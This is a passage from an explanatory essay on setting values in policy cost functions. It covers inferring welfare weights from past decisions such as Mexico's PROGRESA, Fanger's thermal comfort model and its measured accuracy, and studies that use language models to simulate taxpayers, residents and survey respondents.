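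A city could bring together a random group of residents, let them question engineers and people who have lived through outages, and then ask for their choices. It could then compute the schemes those choices imply and show them to the group. The kidney committee worked in roughly this way. It changed its formula after seeing how its first weights affected the hardest-to-match patients, and Pivo and colleagues built it a website for exploring the results. But the committee's members had years to learn the subject. Residents who spent that long on heating policy might no longer choose as their neighbours would, because they would know far more. Confident speakers can also sway a group, so it makes sense to record each person's choices privately before and after the discussion and publish the difference.

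## Inferring values from past decisions

A government's past decisions may be better evidence of what it cared about than survey answers, because the government spent real money and left some people without help, while survey respondents give up nothing by answering. The inverse problem is to infer, from what a government did and what it achieved, which cost function would have led to the same decisions. Rosenfeld and Xu note that one can pose this problem for any policy based on predictions.

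### Working backwards from a ranking

Suppose a benefit is worth 3 units to a household in group X and 1 unit to a household in group Y, and a policy gives both the same priority. If priority depends on the gain multiplied by the welfare weight, then

weight of X × 3 = weight of Y × 1

and X's implied weight is a third of Y's. The policy looks even-handed, but it treats three units for X as no better than one unit for Y. If it had ranked X first, we could conclude only that X's weight is more than a third of Y's, which leaves open whether the policy favours X at all.

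Most decisions give inequalities of this kind. A council that chose scheme Q over scheme P acted as if avoiding an hour without heat were worth at least 5 euros. If it then rejected a scheme that cost 12 euros per hour avoided, its rate seems to lie between 5 and 12. But if it accepted another scheme at 15 euros per hour the next year, no single rate fits all three decisions. The analyst then has to allow for errors and look for the rate that makes the decisions most probable, as with survey answers.

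Economists have worked on this problem for half a century. McFadden (1976), in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy*, studied how the California Division of Highways chose freeway routes and looked for a rule that fit its choices. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) credits Christiansen (1977) with doing the same for taxes, by finding the welfare weights that would make an existing tax system optimal.

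### PROGRESA, step by step

The tax studies consider one household characteristic (income before tax) and one outcome (income after tax). *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025; published in the Review of Economic Studies in 2026) extends the approach to policies that rank people on many characteristics and affect several outcomes. The paper examines PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor families an average of 197 pesos a month (about $20) if they kept up doctor's visits and school attendance. Within poor villages, the government ranked households by a poverty score based on income, occupation, housing materials, indigenous language and other characteristics.

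The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each household gains. The government started the programme in 320 randomly chosen villages in 1998 and made 186 others wait until 2000. Comparing the two groups shows how the effects vary with a household's characteristics, which gives a predicted gain for every household in consumption, children's sick days and missed school days.
2. Write the value of enrolling household i as ΔSᵢ = w(xᵢ) × (a + Σⱼ bⱼ · Δvᵢⱼ). Here Δvᵢⱼ is the household's predicted gain on outcome j, bⱼ is the weight on that outcome, a is the value of enrolling a household whatever the measured effects, and w(xᵢ) is the welfare weight of a household with characteristics xᵢ.
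3. Turn the ranking into inequalities. If household i ranks above household k, then ΔSᵢ plus an error is greater than ΔSₖ plus an error.
4. Use an ordered logit model to find the weights that make the whole ranking most probable. The model treats the ranking as a series of choices, in which the government picks the top household from the full list, then the next from those that remain, and so on. The probability of picking household i is exp(ΔSᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(ΔS) over all the households still on the list.

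For example, if one set of weights gives three households values of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49. If another set gives the same households values of 0, 1 and 2, the probability of the same order is about 0.02, so the computer picks the first set over the second.

In step 2, if welfare weights could depend on every characteristic that affects a household's gain, favouritism alone could explain any ranking, even with all the outcome weights set to zero. The analyst therefore needs some characteristics that affect gains but that officials had no reason to favour. Björkegren and colleagues use details of who lives in the household, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34. If officials did care about one of these details, the weights would be wrong.

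### What the ranking implied

The table shows the results for 7,767 households with young and school-age children. The figures are logarithms of weights, so a positive number means the characteristic raises a household's weight. The first column shows only who ranked higher, without accounting for the programme's effects. The last column comes from a 2023 survey of 429 Mexican residents.

| Characteristic | Ranking alone | Implied weight, 1999 score | Implied weight, 2003 score | Residents' weight |
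|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.606 | −0.174 | 0.062 | 0.065 |
| Income (logarithm) | −0.237 | −0.190 | −0.072 | −0.071 |
| Each household member | 0.116 | 0.104 | 0.086 | 0.015 |
| Each year of the head's age | −0.020 | −0.016 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.007 | −0.727 | −0.416 | −0.065 |

Based on the ranking alone, an indigenous household counted 1.83 times as much as a similar non-indigenous household. But indigenous households also gained more from the programme, especially in consumption, and the ratio falls to 0.84 once the model includes those gains. In the published paper's summary, Björkegren and colleagues conclude that the programme gave indigenous households "no higher welfare weight". An earlier draft, *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022), estimated a weight 11.7% lower than that of other households.

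"No higher" is the safer conclusion. In the published paper, the implied weight on indigenous families turns slightly positive if the model measures consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, or if it uses only eligibility instead of the full ranking. In both cases it is still much smaller, relative to the other weights, than the ranking suggests. There is therefore good evidence that the ranking overstated any favouritism, but only weak evidence that the programme disfavoured indigenous families.

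The weights on outcomes are harder to interpret, because families decide how to spend the money. A family that already divides its budget as it thinks best gains about as much from spending a little more on food as from saving a little more. A government that deferred to families would therefore value giving them the cash and not care how they used it. The data are clearly inconsistent with such deference. According to the model, about 55% of the programme's value came from making the transfer at all, 45% from higher consumption, and less than 1% from health and schooling. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in *The hidden values in government policy decisions*, suggest that officials may have worried that parents were spending too little on their children.

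The 1% is the weight on missed school days multiplied by the programme's effect on them. That effect was close to zero on average, so the share would be small even if the weight were large. The small share therefore does not show that the Mexican government cared almost nothing about schools. Policy documents named children's health and education as goals.

### Comparing the programme with its public

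Björkegren and colleagues describe the programme's values as similar to those of the residents they surveyed. The two sets of weights have the same signs for income, household size and education, but often differ in size. Residents' penalty for a household head who finished middle school is less than a tenth of the programme's. Residents also favoured indigenous households slightly and put more weight on children's health. The survey took place more than twenty years after the government designed the score, so some of the difference may reflect changes in opinion.

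The method can also produce a ranking from a given set of weights. With the residents' weights, average consumption would have been about 1.4% higher than under the actual programme, and children would have been sick and missed school slightly less. But the priority for indigenous households would have risen from 0.606 to 2.289, so many of the families receiving the money would have been different. A council that compared only average results could easily miss this change.

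Pursuing a single goal leads to stranger rankings. Because the programme improved school attendance more among richer households, a government that cared only about attendance would have given them priority, which few people who say that education comes first would expect.

### Learning a planner's attitude to inequality

Besides the welfare weights, a social welfare function reflects an attitude to inequality. In the power mean, a lower exponent q gives more priority to people who are worse off. In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) ask whether a computer could learn q from a policymaker's choices between pairs of options, given everyone's utility under each option.

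In the earlier example with three households, scheme C beats A if q is below about 0.5 and beats B if q is above about −0.95. A council's choice of C over both implies that its q lies between those values, even if the councillors don't know what a power mean is. Further choices narrow the range.

Pardeshi and colleagues work out how many choices this takes. If everyone's welfare weight is known, only q has to be learned. As q rises, the preferred option in a pair can switch at most 2d − 1 times, where d is the number of people. So m pairs divide the possible values of q into at most (2d − 1)m + 1 intervals, and the predicted choices are the same throughout each interval. The power mean can therefore produce at most that many of the 2ᵐ conceivable patterns of choices. Once 2ᵐ exceeds this limit, some patterns fit no q, so finding a q that fits the observed choices starts to be informative.

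For 1,000 people, this happens at 15 pairs, and for a million people, at 26. Reaching a given accuracy takes more examples, but the number needed also grows slowly, in proportion to log d. If a known share ρ of the recorded choices is wrong, the number needed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ρ)², which is 4 when a quarter are wrong and 25 when 40% are.

If the welfare weights are also unknown, the computer has to learn a separate number for nearly every person, and the number of past decisions it needs grows in proportion to d log d, where d is the number of people. Going from 1,000 people to a million multiplies that number by about 2,000. No city council makes enough decisions for this, so a practical method has to assume that weights depend on a few characteristics, such as income and household size, as Björkegren and colleagues do.

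To test their program, Pardeshi and colleagues used the models of 18 people's views from the food donation service in *WeBuildAI*, not the service's actual decisions. They picked a q of −1.62 and random weights, generated choices from these with some errors, and checked whether the program could recover the numbers. With more data and fewer errors, it recovered the weights more accurately. It recovered q less reliably, probably because changing a negative q has little effect on which option wins. An inaccurate q matters little for predicting the next choice, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to report how much a planner cares about the poor.

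The experiment shows that the program can find a power mean when decisions follow one. It gives no evidence that real officials' decisions do. The utilities would also be hard to obtain for the decisions that Pardeshi and colleagues use as motivation, such as closing schools during the Covid-19 pandemic.

### Law as a record of public choices

Laws and court rulings are a much larger record of public decisions than any one programme's rankings. John Nay, who works on law and AI, has proposed that AI systems learn society's values from this record. His proposal treats law as information about what people want and how to interpret vague instructions, not as a way to punish AI systems that break it.

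Nay's case begins with a problem that lawyers share with the designers of cost functions. Neither can list in advance what should happen in every situation. The people who write contracts and laws can't foresee every dispute, so the law relies partly on standards, such as a trustee's duty to act in the client's interest, which courts apply to new facts. Each ruling records a situation, what somebody did, and whether it was acceptable. An AI model could learn to predict the verdict from the situation and the action, with lawyers checking a sample of its answers.

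A city setting heating policy could use this approach for questions that a formula in euros and hours can't settle. If courts have ruled many times on how long a landlord may leave a tenant without heat, and on which excuses count, their rulings contain distinctions that a councillor would struggle to write down. Nay also argues that law has a legitimacy that a company's or researcher's choice of values lacks, because democratic institutions make the law and can amend it.

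But law is a better guide to what is forbidden than to which of the permitted options is best. Vouchers, pipe repairs and backup boilers are presumably all legal, so the council can't choose among them by consulting the law. Court cases are also an unusual sample of disputes, since many tenants with a good complaint can't afford to sue. And laws have permitted slavery and denied women the vote. Nay endorses the democratic process of making and changing law, not all current law, and wants less lobbying and less capture of regulators by the industries they oversee. But a model trained on legal texts learns what that process had produced by a certain date. If voters change their minds, someone has to retrain the model, and until then it will apply values that the public has rejected.

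The proposal is more convincing as a way to set constraints than as a way to set weights. A planning algorithm that takes into account why courts protect tenants is less likely to recommend something outrageous, and the council can still decide how to weigh lower bills against fewer outages.

### Omissions, mistakes and lobbying

All of these methods find the weights that best explain a decision, given the outcomes that the analyst has measured. Björkegren and colleagues state in their 2022 draft that the method assigns no value to any outcome left out. Suppose a council spends 60 euros per household on repairs that avoid four hours without heat, which implies that it values each hour at 15 euros or more. If the repairs also created local jobs that councillors valued at 40 euros per household, the four hours need to be worth only the other 20 euros, or 5 euros each. An analyst who leaves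 out the jobs would therefore set the minimum value of an hour three times too high.

The same thing can happen with characteristics of people. If officials discriminate by race and the analyst includes only income in the model, the result may look like a preference about income. Analysts can reduce this risk by including every characteristic that might have influenced decisions, especially those that officials would rather not discuss.

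Mistakes cause a different problem, because the method assumes that decision makers knew what their decisions would achieve. PROGRESA's designers ranked households before the experiment had shown who gained most. They classified households as poor or not poor by income per person, then built a score that approximated this classification from other characteristics. A weight of 0.84 for indigenous families may therefore result from officials trying to find the poor without knowing who would benefit most, rather than from anyone's opinion of those families.

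Courts have the same difficulty. A judge who jails a low-risk defendant may have misjudged the risk, but UChicago Crime Lab (2024) notes that the judge may also have different priorities or know something that isn't in the data. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) sets out conditions under which researchers can tell systematic mistakes from preferences. In New York City, at least 20% of judges make such mistakes about the risk of misconduct, according to an estimate quoted in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. A cost function fitted to those judges' decisions could therefore include their errors as though they were values.

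Political pressure can also be mistaken for a value. Before national elections, the major Dutch parties give a government research bureau detailed tax and benefit plans. *Redistributive Politics and the Tyranny of the Middle Class* (Zoutman, Jacobs and Jongen, 2016) calculates the welfare weights that would make the 2002 plans of four parties optimal. All four, including the Socialist Party, gave middle incomes a higher weight than the poor and stayed close to the weights implied by the existing system. The Socialist Party is unlikely to have believed that a euro did more good in a middle-class household than in a poor one. Zoutman and colleagues stay neutral about motives but suggest several explanations, including competition for middle-class votes, the need to form coalitions and vested interests that block reform.

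The plans also implied a slightly negative weight for the rich. The top tax rates were above the level that raises the most revenue, so lowering them a little would have left both the rich and the treasury better off. Such a rate is optimal only if a gain for the rich counts as a loss for society. A more charitable explanation is that the parties expected high earners to react less to taxes than the researchers estimated, in which case the negative weight disappears. The published version, *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties* (Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman, 2017), puts the weight of the rich close to zero and calls all the figures "political weights". That name is better because it doesn't suggest that the parties had calculated what was good for society.

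Analysts can sometimes test for political influence directly. *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy* tests whether political factors affected freeway routes. But analysts can test only for influences that somebody has recorded, and lobbyists rarely publish records of their meetings.

### From "was chosen" to "should be chosen"

Even if an analyst solved all these problems and knew exactly which cost function a government had followed, this would not show that the function was good. The Seattle dialysis committee may have applied its values consistently, but that is no reason for another committee to adopt them.

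Using a government's past choice to decide what the next government should choose requires a further premise, for instance that the officials were well informed and treated people fairly. Pardeshi and colleagues rely on a similar premise when they propose imitating a successful policymaker in future dilemmas. The premise is sometimes reasonable, since a rule that has survived several changes of government and many public complaints may reflect lessons that nobody wrote down. But it has to be defended with evidence from outside the ranking, because the inverse method fits good and bad decisions equally well.

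Björkegren and colleagues propose a more modest use, which they call a value audit. An audit estimates how much weight a policy gives one group's gain relative to another's, assuming that the chosen outcomes are the ones that matter and that officials knew the policy's effects. Officials can respond by defending the weight, changing the policy, or pointing to an outcome the auditor left out. Each response would give residents new information. When Mexico revised the poverty score in 2003, the implied weight on low incomes fell by more than half. Auditing the draft score could have shown the public this before the change took effect. Civil society groups can also run audits without the government's permission if they have the data.

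An audit answers the objection about what ought to be valued, because it makes no recommendations. Omitted outcomes and mistaken beliefs can still distort its results, so a careful auditor would publish results for several plausible lists of outcomes. If the sign of a weight changes from one list to another, as it did for indigenous households when the list left out consumption, the results from one list aren't enough to accuse the government of favouritism.

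The main practical obstacle is a lack of suitable data, since few policies begin with an experiment. A city that can repair the heating on only a few streets each winter could run one by drawing lots among streets with similar needs, much as Mexico did with villages. It would then learn how much different households gain from reliable heat, and could check whether its schedule for the remaining streets implies weights the council is willing to defend in public.

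## Simulating people's welfare and discomfort

Drawing lots among streets takes a whole winter, and the streets that lose the draw stay cold. The city could instead build a model of its residents, run every heating scheme on the model, and read the residents' discomfort off the output. The cost function would then contain a term like

D(p) = sum over residents and hours of d(conditions under policy p)

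where d takes the conditions in which a resident spends one hour and returns a number for how bad that hour is. A computer can work out D for thousands of schemes overnight, including schemes too harsh to try on anybody. The value of the exercise depends on d, and engineers have used one version of d for half a century.

### Fanger's model of thermal comfort

In 1970, the Danish engineer P. O. Fanger published a model that predicts whether people will feel too warm or too cold in a room. It is based on climate-chamber experiments with 1,396 people, mostly of student age. ISO's *Ergonomics of the thermal environment* (2025), the current international standard, still uses it. The model's six inputs are the person's activity and clothing, the air temperature, the temperature of the surrounding surfaces, the air speed and the humidity.

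From these, the model calculates the thermal load L, which is the heat that the body produces minus the heat that it would lose if its skin temperature and sweating were at comfortable levels. Engineering ToolBox's *Predicted Mean Vote Index (PMV)* gives the next step:

PMV = (0.303 · exp(−0.036M) + 0.028) · L

M is the body's heat production in watts per square metre of skin. PMV, the predicted mean vote, is the average answer a large group would give on a scale from −3 (cold) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (hot). For a tenant sitting still, M is about 70 and the bracket comes to 0.052, so a load of −19 watts per square metre gives a PMV of −1, or "slightly cool".

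A second formula turns the average vote into the predicted percentage of dissatisfied people, whom Fanger took to be those voting at least two points away from neutral:

PPD = 100 − 95 · exp(−0.03353 · PMV⁴ − 0.2179 · PMV²)

The formula predicts that 5% of people will be unhappy with the temperature at a predicted mean vote (PMV) of 0, about 10% at 0.5, and about 26% at 1. Its minimum is 5%, so it predicts that some people will be unhappy even at the ideal temperature.

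Suppose 1,000 tenants lose their heating and their flats cool steadily (the PMV figures are invented):

| Hour of the outage | PMV | Predicted share dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 10% |
| 2 | −1 | 26% |
| 3 | −1.5 | 51% |
| 4 | −2 | 77% |
| 5 | −2.5 | 93% |
| 6 | −3 | 99% |

The first three hours add up to about 870 hours of dissatisfaction, and all six add up to about 3,570. A six-hour outage therefore counts as about four times as bad as a three-hour one, which fits most people's experience better than a plain count of hours. But after the sixth hour, nearly everyone is already dissatisfied, so the hourly figure can hardly rise. An hour at 2 degrees would then count the same as an hour at 12 degrees, even though it is far more dangerous. ISO limits the standard to moderate conditions and has separate standards for extreme ones.

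### Fanger's model against real votes

*Analysis of the accuracy on PMV* (Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues, 2019) compared the predicted mean vote (PMV), a model of how warm or cold people feel, with the votes people cast in real buildings. It used about 56,800 records from a database of more than 50 field studies around the world. The model picked the right point on the seven-point scale 34% of the time. Random guessing would be right 14% of the time, but guessing "neutral" every time would have been right for about 41% of these records. In homes, the model's accuracy was 25%.

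The model's group averages were also inaccurate, which matters because Fanger designed it for groups and a council cares about groups. Where the model predicts an average vote of −2, the line that Cheung and colleagues fitted to the data implies about −0.7. People in rooms that the model predicted would feel cool mostly felt neutral or slightly cool.

The model's predictions of dissatisfaction (PPD) did no better. In rooms classed as neutral, where the model predicts that 5% of people will be dissatisfied, about 25% of the votes were "unacceptable". The share was also about 25% in rooms classed as cool or cold, where the model predicts that most people will be dissatisfied. On the cold side, then, PPD was almost useless for predicting how many people would object. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, dropped PPD from its comfort standard in 2017. Cheung and colleagues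 also found that a simple model using only air temperature was more accurate on this database than Fanger's model with all six inputs.

Most of the error comes from predicting how warm or cool people feel. If the planner already knows that they feel between slightly cool and slightly warm, the formula for the predicted percentage dissatisfied (PPD) gives about the right share of complaints. Cheung and colleagues think the predictions fail mainly because people adapt, for instance by putting on a jumper, and have more ways to do this at home. A vote of "acceptable" doesn't prove that the cold is harmless, since a pensioner with one heated room might vote the same way.

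Tartarini and Schiavon (2025), in *On the accuracy of ASHRAE and ISO PMV models*, advise using PMV only between −0.5 and 0.5, to judge whether a large group would find a room neutral. Outside that range, it shows whether people feel warmer or cooler than neutral but can't distinguish slightly cool from cold, a distinction a council needs when comparing long and short outages. They also found that 54% of people who felt "slightly cool" wanted to be warmer, though researchers usually count such people as comfortable. There is little data at the extremes, so it is uncertain how well the model performs in an unheated flat in January.

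*Replication of Thermal Comfort Cohort Models* (2026) reports that models that learn from one occupant's own feedback do much better. These models need many answers from each person, so researchers have tried predicting a newcomer's preferences from the answers of similar people. The replication found no support for the claim that this improves predictions. For now, a city still has to ask a particular tenant to find out when they are cold, which simulation was meant to make unnecessary.

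### Who sets the price of discomfort

*Personalized Building Climate Control with Contextual Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) measures a room's discomfort by its average predicted percentage of dissatisfied occupants (PPD) during the day, leaving clothing, activity and every other input except indoor temperature at default values. Even if PPD predicted discomfort perfectly, somebody would still have to decide how many euros of heating it is worth spending to lower it by one percentage point.

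*Humidity-Aware Model Predictive Control for Residential Air Conditioning* (2024) describes a controller that sets this price automatically. Every 12 hours, it tries a range of prices, picks the lowest one that keeps the forecast average PPD below 10%, and adds 10% to that price in case the forecast is wrong. The resulting price was higher on warmer days.

Like Kantorovich's shadow prices, this price depends on a choice people made, in this case the 10% limit. A 15% limit would have put a lower price on the same occupants' discomfort in the same weather. A city could reasonably set a limit and derive the price from it, because residents can argue about a 10% limit more easily than about a price per percentage point. The city should then publish the limit as a value judgement, not an engineering constant.

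### A simulated pandemic

Researchers have extended the same approach from rooms to economies. The AI Economist, a system from the software company Salesforce, simulates a government and the people or institutions that react to it. Both sides learn by trial and error. The government looks for rules that raise social welfare, and the people or institutions look for their best response to those rules. Salesforce first used the system to design income taxes.

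In *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021) simulated infections, vaccinations and unemployment during the Covid-19 pandemic, fitting the simulation to American data. In the simulation, the 50 states and Washington, D.C. each chose how strictly to close businesses and restrict daily life, and the federal government chose how much to pay citizens directly. Each government maximised a weighted combination of health, which depended on deaths, and the economy, which depended on output.

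The rules the system learned achieved significantly higher welfare in simulation than the policies governments had followed. They also remained effective when Trott and colleagues made the simulation's infection rates too high or too low.

The smallest actor in this simulation is a state, so it doesn't model any individual's welfare, and discomfort appears only as the number of deaths multiplied by a weight. The simulation forecasts deaths under each policy, but the weight on a death has to come from outside it. The learned rules did well across a wide range of weights, so the method doesn't depend on one choice of weight. Trott and colleagues call their work "descriptive, not normative" for reasons like this, since real governments pursue more goals than a two-term formula contains.

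### A hundred simulated taxpayers

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates 100 individual workers. Each is a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, prompted with a description of a person's age, job and opinions about tax. The workers' earning power follows American census data. In each step, the model outputs how many hours a week its character works, and income is hours times earning power. The same language model, with a different prompt, acts as the planner. It sets tax rates for seven income brackets, then changes them after the workers have had 128 steps to adjust. The simulation divides the tax revenue equally among all workers.

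The utility of each worker is

u = (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − ψ · l^δ − (1 − s) · φ

The first term is the value of income after tax, c, and η sets how quickly extra money loses value, as in the Treasury's welfare weights. The second term is the burden of working l hours. The third term represents discomfort, where s is 1 if the language model classifies its character as satisfied with the tax system and 0 otherwise, and φ is the penalty for being dissatisfied. The planner maximises the sum of u/z, where z is the worker's income before tax.

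Karten and colleagues decided that taxes one bracket away from what suits a character should halve that character's utility. They then used language models to find a matching value of φ. The researchers therefore assumed the size of the discomfort without involving any taxpayers.

The size of the penalty for each dissatisfied worker can change which policy scores higher. Suppose tax schedule A scores 100 before penalties and leaves ten workers dissatisfied, while schedule B scores 92 and leaves two dissatisfied. (The figures are invented, and all workers have the same weight.) A scores higher, by 95 to 91, if the penalty is 0.5 per dissatisfied worker, but B scores higher, by 88 to 80, if the penalty is 2.

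Text written by a language model also determines who counts as dissatisfied. One character is an entrepreneur for whom "higher taxes feel like a punishment for success". In one example, this character pays an effective rate of about 22%, and the model's reasoning sets a limit of 25%, so the verdict is "satisfied". A tax rate a few points higher could trigger the entire penalty. Real people's irritation presumably grows more gradually, and a real entrepreneur might not have a limit at 25%.

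Weighting people by the inverse of their income favours the poor a second time, because the utility function already favours them. If η is 1 and taxes are small, an extra dollar counts four times as much for a worker with half the income, with a factor of two from the utility curve and another from the weight. The weight also depends on how much people choose to work, since a worker who halves their hours doubles their weight.

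With tax years of 128 steps, the planner reached about 90% of the benchmark optimum. With 8 or 16 steps, the workers had too little time to adapt and the planner reached less than 65%. In the version with the satisfaction penalty, its tax schedule raised simulated welfare by 93% over the actual federal tax rates. Karten and colleagues then searched around the planner's solution and found a schedule that raised welfare by 114%.

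These results show that a language model can optimise this formula fairly well. They don't show that Americans would be 93% better off, because the formula's measure of welfare includes a penalty of assumed size, applied to the opinions of invented characters. When Karten and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-4o, the result rose from 90% to 98% of the maximum. Better models get closer to the formula's maximum, but this doesn't make the formula a more accurate description of people.

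### Predicting how satisfied people are

A more direct test of simulated welfare is to describe a real person to a language model, have it predict their life satisfaction, and compare the prediction with what they reported. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee et al., 2025) did this with GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, using survey data from 64,000 people in 64 countries.

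In the preprint *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), the language models' predictions were off by an average of 1.57 to 1.80 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.37 for an ordinary regression. The comparison slightly favors the regression, which was fitted to other respondents' answers to the same survey, while the language models had only a description of each person and what they had learned in training. But a city that has a survey can run the regression, which is cheaper and more accurate. The language models would be most useful where no survey exists, and there the study's results give more cause for concern.

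The errors were largest for people with low life satisfaction, the people a welfare policy most needs to identify. The models also understated how much satisfaction rises with income and with feeling free to run one's own life, and most of them overstated the benefit of education. In the survey, satisfaction rose much more steeply with income in poorer countries, but the models predicted nearly the same slope everywhere. A city that used these predictions to value fuel vouchers would probably undervalue them for the households that need them most.

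Differences between countries also mostly disappeared in the models' predictions. After adjustment for income, health and other personal characteristics, countries in the survey ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 above it. In the predictions, nearly all countries were within half a point of the United States, even though the descriptions named the country.

To find out why, Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave the models made-up findings about things such as hearing unicorn voices or having a dinosaur companion. One was supposed to raise life satisfaction and the other to lower it. They then described cases in between, which the findings hadn't covered. In three of the four models, predictions shifted gradually between the two as the wording changed. They conclude that the models rely on similarity of language instead of understanding. A person who knew nothing else about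 unicorns might well interpolate in the same way, so the experiment is better evidence of how the models generalise than of a failure to understand. It does suggest why the models overrate education, which people often write about as a route to a good life.

More detailed simulations don't solve the problem. *CitySim* (Bougie and Watanabe, 2025) simulated 1,000 residents of Tokyo, each run by GPT-4o mini, with homes, jobs, friends and memories. The residents' time use closely matched a national survey, and their trips peaked at the right hours. To test wellbeing, Bougie and Watanabe matched simulated people to 1,200 real survey respondents, simulated three weeks of their lives, and then asked them the same questions. The answers sorted people into five levels of wellbeing.

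The test is scored with macro F1, which combines the share of predictions at each level that are correct with the share of people at that level the system finds. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing among five equally common levels would score about 0.2. CitySim scored 0.36, and older simulators of the same kind scored between 0.19 and 0.28. A standard statistical method that used only people's activities and locations scored 0.45. So a simulation can reproduce when people take the train and still predict poorly how they feel about their lives. Bougie and Watanabe recommend using simulated people to complement real ones, not to replace them.

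Telling a model more about the respondent does not reliably help either. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compared how Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B answered American survey questions with and without a description of the respondent's age, income, religion and other characteristics. Over more than 70,000 answers, the descriptions brought no clear overall improvement and often made the models' answers match people's real answers less closely. The distortions were mainly in a few questions and in groups with few members in the survey.

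### Matching people's answers and missing the effect of a policy

A council choosing between schemes needs to know how much each scheme would change people's lives. A model can describe their current lives well and still get the change wrong, as in this invented example with average life satisfaction:

| | Without repairs | With repairs | Effect of repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tenants | 6.0 | 6.3 | 0.3 |
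| Model A | 5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Model B | 6.1 | 6.1 | 0 |

Model B's estimates are closer to the tenants' answers in both columns, but a council that relied on them would conclude that repairs don't help. Model A's estimates are all too low by the same half point, so the difference between them still matches the effect of repairs exactly.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found this problem in an experiment with 59,508 people in 62 countries. The original researchers had randomly given each person one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none, and then measured their beliefs, their support for climate policies and their willingness to do a dull task that would get trees planted. Li and Ji had GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku predict each participant's responses from a description of the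 person and the message.

The language models' errors in predicting individual responses were only 7% larger than those of two standard regressions. Their errors in predicting the effects of the messages were 2.1 times as large, at about 9 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 4.3 or 4.4 for the regressions. Anyone who had checked only the individual responses would have thought the two kinds of model were about equally good.

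When Li and Ji gave the models real answers from six similar people as examples, the errors on individual responses fell in all three models, but the errors on effects rose in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions about planting trees, the error on effects rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A different prompt, which led the models through a psychological theory of environmental behaviour, reduced the errors on effects in eight of nine combinations, but someone choosing prompts by their fit to individual responses would have had no consistent reason to pick it.

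The predictions were worst for people's behaviour. The correlation between believing in climate change and planting trees was only 0.11 in the real data, but 0.39 in GPT-4o mini's predictions and 0.75 when the model was given the psychological prompt. The simulated participants' actions matched their beliefs far more closely than real participants' did. A city that used such a model to simulate an energy-saving campaign might wrongly predict that tenants who agree with the campaign will also turn down their radiators.

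Li and Ji found no consistent link between the two kinds of accuracy in two further experiments with 20,785 people. All three experiments concern climate change, so the gap may be smaller in other fields. The language models in these studies are also small or old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones may make smaller errors. Researchers would still need to check a stronger model's predicted effects against measured effects, because the arithmetic in the table above is the same for any model.

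### Simulation as a cheap first screen

Li and Ji suggest still using simulation to generate ideas and to decide which ones deserve a trial with real people. The model has to rank the better schemes near the top, but it doesn't need to estimate the size of their effects accurately. Some earlier studies they review found that language models often predicted the direction and order of effects correctly while exaggerating their size.

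Suppose the city has 40 versions of its voucher scheme and can afford to try five. If it chooses them at random, the best version has a one-in-eight chance of a trial. A simulation that ranks the best version in its top five half of the time would raise that chance to one in two, for very little money. Karten and colleagues, for example, ran their 100 workers on a single graphics processor. The risk is that the simulation rejects good versions and nobody finds out. The city could guard against that by giving one of the five places to a version picked at random from the rejects. If the rejects keep doing as well as the favourites, the simulation isn't helping the city choose and the city can stop using it.

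The trials would also provide the data needed to calibrate a simulation. If the simulation predicts effects twice as large as those measured in several trials, the city can halve the simulation's later predictions, at least for similar schemes.

Even a screen has political consequences, because residents never get to debate the schemes that it removes. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, proposed three rules at a workshop of CHI 2026, a conference on how people interact with computers:

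1. Do not treat simulations of marginalised populations as neutral technical outputs.
2. Do not simulate populations without their participation.
3. Do not simulate without accountability.

The first rule concerns records that already reflect discrimination. If a city has neglected a district for decades, its residents may have stopped reporting faults, and a simulation fitted to the reports will predict that they hardly mind outages. More data of the same kind wouldn't correct this error, and once the prediction is in a policy document, people building later models may treat it as fact. Luo and colleagues therefore want developers to check such simulations against what the community itself says, and to state which kinds of behaviour the model can't represent.

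Under the second rule, residents help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, instead of commenting on the results afterwards. Luo and colleagues treat any divergence between the model and the community's reports as a failure of the model. This goes too far, because people can misjudge the effects of a policy or get used to bad conditions. A divergence is a good reason to investigate, and sometimes the investigation will support the model.

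Under the third rule, a named person or body must take responsibility for every important choice, someone other than the party that commissioned the simulation must validate it, and people must have a way to contest its use. In the tax simulation, a named person or body would have to sign off on the decision that dissatisfaction halves a worker's utility.

Luo and colleagues also worry that accurate simulations could be misused. An accurate model of how immigrants respond to policy could help a government design better services for them, or find the most effective way to drive them out. The three rules offer little protection against a government that wants to drive immigrants out, because it would be unlikely to adopt the rules.

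Following the rules also takes time, which is most of what simulation saves. Consulting residents about each of 40 variants would be absurd. It seems sensible to involve them when the city decides what the simulation should measure and again when it publishes the list of rejected schemes.

### Could a simulated person suffer?

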